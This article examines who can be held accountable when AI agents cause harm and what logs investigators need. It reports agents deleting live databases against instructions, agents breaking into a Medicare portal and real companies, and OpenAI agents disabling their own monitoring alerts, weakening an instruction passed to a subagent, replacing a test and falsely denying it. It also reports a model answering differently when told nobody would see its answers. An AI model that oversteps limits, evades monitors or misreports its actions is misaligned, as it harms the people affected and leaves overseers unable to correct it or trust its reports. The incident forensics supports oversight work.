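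In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a collision. User attribution could make this worse if companies stop investigating once they find a name in the log. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group advised companies to name an accountable human for every decision and also to hold developers and deployers responsible. SmarterArticles points out that it is much easier to produce a name than to explain how responsibility is shared.

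People do not necessarily hold a developer more responsible when an overseer has fewer choices. In an experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), an AI system left the people overseeing a task six, four, two or one option to choose from. Participants' judgements of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change with the number of options. An investigator should therefore find out what the overseer could have done, rather than rely on how responsible people feel the overseer was.

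Some of that evidence already exists. In Check Point's dashboard, ordinary users can see the policies, but only administrators can edit them or turn off prompt logging. The list of roles at the employee's firm could therefore show that the employee couldn't change the threshold. If employees had to approve payments, the firm should also keep a copy of what the approval screen showed, because nobody can catch a changed account number that the screen left out.

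In a January 2026 report quoted by Secure Agentics, a blog on the security of AI agents, the UK's data protection regulator doubted that making end users responsible for governance would be "workable in all cases". The regulator suggested that suppliers may eventually have to build in stronger controls before deployment.

### How many organisations can trace an agent's action

Most of the available surveys come from companies that sell products to fix the problems they report. In a survey of 353 IT professionals published in May 2025 by SailPoint, an identity software company, 52% said their companies could track and audit the data that AI agents used or shared.

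The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published a survey of 285 IT and security professionals in February 2026. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned it. Only 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human in all their systems. About a third said their agents used shared service accounts.

The two results don't contradict each other, because knowing what data an agent used is easier than knowing who was behind it. Neither is a very reliable estimate for companies in general. Even with a random sample of 285, the 28% would have a margin of error of about five percentage points, and people who answer surveys about agent security are not a random sample. Both sponsors also benefit if buyers think tracing is difficult.

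The survey may also be biased in the opposite direction, because respondents reported what they believed they could do. A company that has never tried to trace a disputed payment may not know that its sign-in records expire after 30 days. A better survey would ask each company to pick an agent's action from six weeks ago and name the person behind it.

### Objections to fuller logging

Cost is the weakest objection to storing requests, at least for a firm of this size. Check Point accepts up to 1 MB of text per request from enterprise customers. If the firm's agent made 40 tool calls a day and every request reached that limit, a year of requests would total less than 15 GB, which costs very little to store.

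The security objection is more serious, because a log of everything the agent saw may include passwords and access keys. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting applications to models, disclosed a case in which guardrail logging exposed such secrets. If a custom guardrail returned the full request data, the software copied it unchanged into its logs and traces. Anyone with access to the logs or traces could then read the secrets and use them to commit another theft.

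The usual solution is to remove credentials before storing the log, since an investigator seldom needs the password itself. NeuralTrust, a small guardrail vendor, does this but stores names and account numbers as written unless the customer sets a rule to mask them. It never stores attached files, so if the forged invoice arrived as an attachment, its log would not contain the document that caused the loss, and the firm would need to keep the original.

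Recording enough for an investigation is harder to reconcile with privacy. Full traces contain clients' bank details and employees' conversations, and an employer could use them to monitor staff. European data protection law requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it. A firm that stores everything for six years in case somebody sues will struggle to show that it needs all that data.

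Firms can reduce this conflict by keeping some fields longer than others. They could keep identifiers, verdicts and policy versions for years, delete most message text after a few months, and keep the full trace for longer only when a payment is large or goes to a new account. Under that rule, the firm would have kept the full trace for the $180,000 payment without having to store most of the conversations in which employees asked the agent about routine bills.

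Account numbers need more care because an ordinary hash doesn't hide them well. An eight-digit number has only 100 million possible values, so a computer can quickly hash every one and find the match. A keyed hash mixes in a secret key, so nobody without the key can do this. The same account still always produces the same code, so the log could show that the firm had paid this supplier eleven times under one code and the twelfth time under another. An investigator could spot the forgery without seeing any account numbers, and would need the key or the bank's records only to find out where the money went.

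## What investigators could establish after real incidents

Since 2025, AI agents have deleted companies' live databases and broken into other organisations' systems. The published accounts show which records people had when they tried to work out what happened. The two database deletions are similar to the case of the family photographs, but none of the incidents involved a stolen payment.

### Two deleted databases

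In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software founders, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, after he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him the data couldn't be recovered, but Replit's restore function worked when he tried it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, promised a refund and said Replit would separate test databases from live ones. Replit supplied the agent, the hosting, the database and the backups, so Lemkin had only one company to complain to.

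In April 2026, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent from Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent ran into a login problem during a routine task in a test copy of the software. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data, but that volume held the live database.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild them from payment records, calendars and emails. Euronews (2026) reported that the outage lasted more than 30 hours.

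Crane and Railway published the same deletion command, so they agree on what the agent did, but they disagree about why one command could do so much damage. The agent used an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Crane says PocketOS created the token only to manage web addresses, and that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed, but the setup process did not make it obvious which one to pick. A dated copy of the setup screen would do much to settle this.

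Crane also believed the backups were gone and the latest usable copy was three months old. But Railway had kept separate disaster backups and restored the data three days after the deletion, "apparently in full", according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). If PocketOS had sued on the second day, it would have claimed for three months of lost bookings that Railway was about to restore. Only Railway could have corrected that claim, and after 30 hours it still couldn't tell Crane whether recovery was possible.

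Railway has since changed its system so that customers can undo any deletion for 48 hours. Tom's Hardware interpreted Railway's post as admitting some culpability, and had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic. Such an admission may be of little use in court, since under the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant generally can't use a repair made after an accident to prove that the defendant was careless.

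Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers. A court would also ask why PocketOS had left such a powerful token where an agent could find it, and why it had no recent backup with another company. No settlement appears to be public, so PocketOS and its customers seem to have borne the losses from that weekend.

### The Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Somebody had asked it to research medical spending, an instruction as innocent as the accounting employee's. The agent ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes its dates from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November at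 a senator's request.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal was vulnerable | 88 |
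| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of old test and training runs. It took another 29 days to send the email, which went to an address for security tips from the public and sat unread for almost 36 hours. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the late disclosure. OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days, and the Australian government for the other nine.

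Establishing what the agent took is harder than establishing when it took it. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), Albanese also told the public that "at this stage" nobody believed the agent had accessed personal information.

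The agency confirmed the vulnerability, which showed that the break-in OpenAI described was possible but not which files the agent had opened. The agency would need its own server logs from June or the agent's trace to establish that. OpenAI offered "supporting evidence", but if the agency relied on that alone, it would have to trust the company whose agent broke in.

Because of the breach, the government has had to set up at least a taskforce and a review by its agencies. No payment from OpenAI appears to have become public.

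### Four intrusions during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills in simulated networks that are supposed to have no internet connection. In four of these exercises, the models could reach the internet, and Claude models attacked real organisations. One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 outside systems, then used a security company's login details to access that company's database. Another attacked a real company that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

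Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the first three incidents. Anthropic began looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It found all three the next day, among 141,006 test runs, and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. The earliest intrusion dated from April, so Anthropic had a full record of it for about three months before anyone read it.

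The first search also missed an intrusion from January because it overlooked a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's September review. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A guardrail vendor that says it has no record of approving a payment may also have missed relevant logs, so the customer should ask which logs it searched and how.

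Anthropic's account of the harm and its cause changed too. In July it wrote that the model attacking the company with the shared name had reached several hundred rows of live data. The September review adds that this model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the open connection and said its models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the targets were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

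Staff investigated the incidents partly by rerunning the models, as researchers have done to trace agents' failures. They restarted Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the software package, partway through its run with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. Its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked the company with the shared name, went ahead much less often when the transcript contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

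A third model had stopped by itself once it recognised that its target was real, and in July Anthropic cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. But the model carried on attacking in most reruns, so that single trace had made it look more careful than it was.

Anthropic could do this work because it had the transcripts, the models and tools for examining the models' internal activity. An accounting firm could not do it, and a deployer that rents a model usually has only the transcript.

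The open connection resulted from a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the test environments. Irregular is the closest to a guardrail vendor of all the companies in these incidents, because its environment was supposed to contain the agent. Anthropic wrote that either company could have prevented the harm by checking the connections or reading the logs. It also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and TechSpot reported that Anthropic later called the incidents a "failure of operational security".

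That wording is generous about fixes, but "as if" leaves Anthropic free to ask Irregular for a contribution later. Neither company has published what their contract said about internet access, so outsiders can't tell whose mistake it was or how the two would divide liability for a victim's claim.

### What an agent's own account is worth

In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents weakened the software that monitors them for misbehaviour. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work. On 3 October, one agent had an instruction not to post messages while searching a Slack channel, and it treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The monitor kept recording, but nobody received an alert. The agent truthfully told the researcher that it had sent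 no messages, but did not mention that it had switched off the alerts.

In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent falsely denied removing a monitor when the user asked it directly. The agent had to copy a setup from an existing program, and another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes how the agent softened this instruction when it passed the job to a subagent, asking for monitoring "as appropriate" to the existing program. Both agents then took the new wording as permission to remove the monitor, and they replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required its absence.

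An investigator who had only the conversation might have believed it. The changed code shows that the monitor was gone, and the message between the two agents shows how a firm prohibition became a loose one. A company that logs only the user's instruction and the final action would not have that message, so the monitor's removal would look like simple disobedience. OpenAI still has no "satisfying explanation" for the behaviour, even though it built the agents and the monitor and holds the records of both.

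Agents' accounts can also be wrong by admitting too much fault. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. It replied that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it was given. Crane presented this as a written confession. Gizmodo's *Claude-Powered Agent Apparently Deletes Company Database, Debases Itself Further in Confession* was more sceptical, noting that agents run on the same obsequious language models as consumer chatbots. Such a model may well write whatever apology the questioner seems to want.

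Parts of the confession can be checked. Railway's account confirms the deletion, and Crane found that the rules the agent quoted were consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. But the agent's own statement is the only evidence that it assumed the deletion would affect only the test copy. That claim matters to Cursor and Anthropic because an honest mistake about Railway's system would put more of the blame on Railway.

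Anthropic now says it made a similar error in July, when it relied too heavily on what Claude had written about its beliefs. When staff questioned Mythos 5 afterwards, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. A lawyer who questions an agent after an accident could therefore get different answers depending on who they say will see them.

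Investigators can't simply discount an agent's denials and trust its admissions, because an agent may also exaggerate the damage it did. Replit's agent told Lemkin that his data was beyond recovery, but he was able to restore it. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on the data.

### How long discovery took and who held the records

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the victim knew |
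|---|---|---|---|
| Replit deletion | July 2025 | The victim | Soon afterwards |
| PocketOS deletion | 24 April 2026 | The victim | Within minutes |
| Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI | 84 days later |
| Anthropic's first three intrusions | From April 2026 | Anthropic | Up to almost four months later |
| Anthropic's fourth intrusion | January 2026 | Anthropic | At least six months later |

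People notice quickly when an agent deletes something they use every day, but they may never notice that an agent has copied it. A payment on a forged invoice falls between the two, because the firm sees the money leave but thinks it has paid a supplier.

The long delays matter because a company that kept its traces and sign-in records for the usual periods would have lost both long before day 84. The Medicare and Anthropic investigations were possible because AI companies had kept huge numbers of transcripts from their own tests and training. An accounting firm has no such reason to keep its agent's transcripts.

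An investigation is simpler when one company holds every record. OpenAI published its findings on the disabled alerts 17 days after the event, without needing logs from anyone else. But nobody outside OpenAI could check those findings against a second set of records. The PocketOS dispute was messier because two companies publicly contradicted each other about tokens and backups, but readers could compare their accounts and see which points remained unresolved.

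Records held outside a company can also expose an incident that the company has kept to itself. In September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had left roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki. The researchers reconstructed the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks without telling the public.

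### Whether a safety layer approved any of these actions

No guardrail vendor's product appears to have approved the harmful action in any of these incidents. The closest examples involve checks that companies built for their own agents.

OpenAI requires an automated reviewer called Auto-Review for all internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. If it was running in the two October cases, as that requirement implies, it let both changes through. OpenAI has since given it specific instructions about monitoring. The gap in its earlier instructions resembles the one in the payment case, where the safety layer had no rule covering a changed account number.

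Cursor also advertised a safeguard. Crane quotes its documentation as describing "Destructive Guardrails" that can stop tool calls from destroying live systems. It isn't publicly known whether this safeguard checked the deletion and allowed it, or never received the request. A lawyer for PocketOS would want to know, because the first would point to a bad detector and the second to a faulty connection or a setting left off.

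Anthropic later tested how several of its safeguards would have handled its first three intrusions. The hacking-detection classifiers shipped with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three, and the classifiers behind Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. A newer monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. However, Anthropic was testing its own products, and nobody had relied on the verdicts.

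Cases involving outside vendors may well exist without having become public. Safety layers regularly miss harmful actions, and when a miss causes a serious loss, several things can keep it quiet:

- The contract between the vendor and the deployer may require both to keep information about the product confidential.
- A low liability cap gives the deployer little reason to sue, so no court papers describe the failure.
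- If the parties settle, they will usually agree to keep the terms secret.
- The record of the verdict may have expired before anybody looked for it.
- The firm may report the loss to its insurer and the police as ordinary invoice fraud, without mentioning an AI agent.

The victim is also unlikely to bring the vendor into the dispute. The accounting firm's client may know only that the firm sent the client's money to a thief, and the firm has little reason to volunteer that it relied on one piece of software to check another.

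### Which incidents become public

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database built mostly from public reports, warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The incidents described here became public in unusual ways. Lemkin and Crane both had an audience on X. Anthropic looked through its transcripts because OpenAI had just disclosed a break-in, and the Medicare emails came out because a senator asked for them. The cluster of intrusions reported in the summer of 2026 therefore partly reflects when companies started searching, and is a poor guide to how often agents carry out such intrusions.

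The sample is also small and leans towards AI companies' own tests, where models ran without their normal safeguards. It includes almost no companies like the accounting firm, which run an ordinary agent behind a purchased safety layer. If their agents sometimes pay forged invoices, the incidents attract little attention, and no research team reads the transcripts.

Most of what is known about the causes of these incidents comes from companies that may have to pay for the harm. Their reports are still useful, particularly where they count against the company. For example, Anthropic had no obvious commercial reason to withdraw its milder explanation from July. But a company also decides what outside investigators may see. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,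 reasoning and collaboration*). They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI set the terms of that review and limited it to roughly the week of the break-in. An earlier Fortune (2026) article dates the first activity leading up to the break-in to May. The researchers could be completely right about that week and still have missed a warning from two months before, which might be the best evidence of carelessness.

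METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for eight weeks, with an option to extend, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators. Anthropic has published one transcript, from the Mythos 5 intrusion, and withheld others to protect the organisations affected. An organisation that wanted the rest for a lawsuit would probably need a court order.
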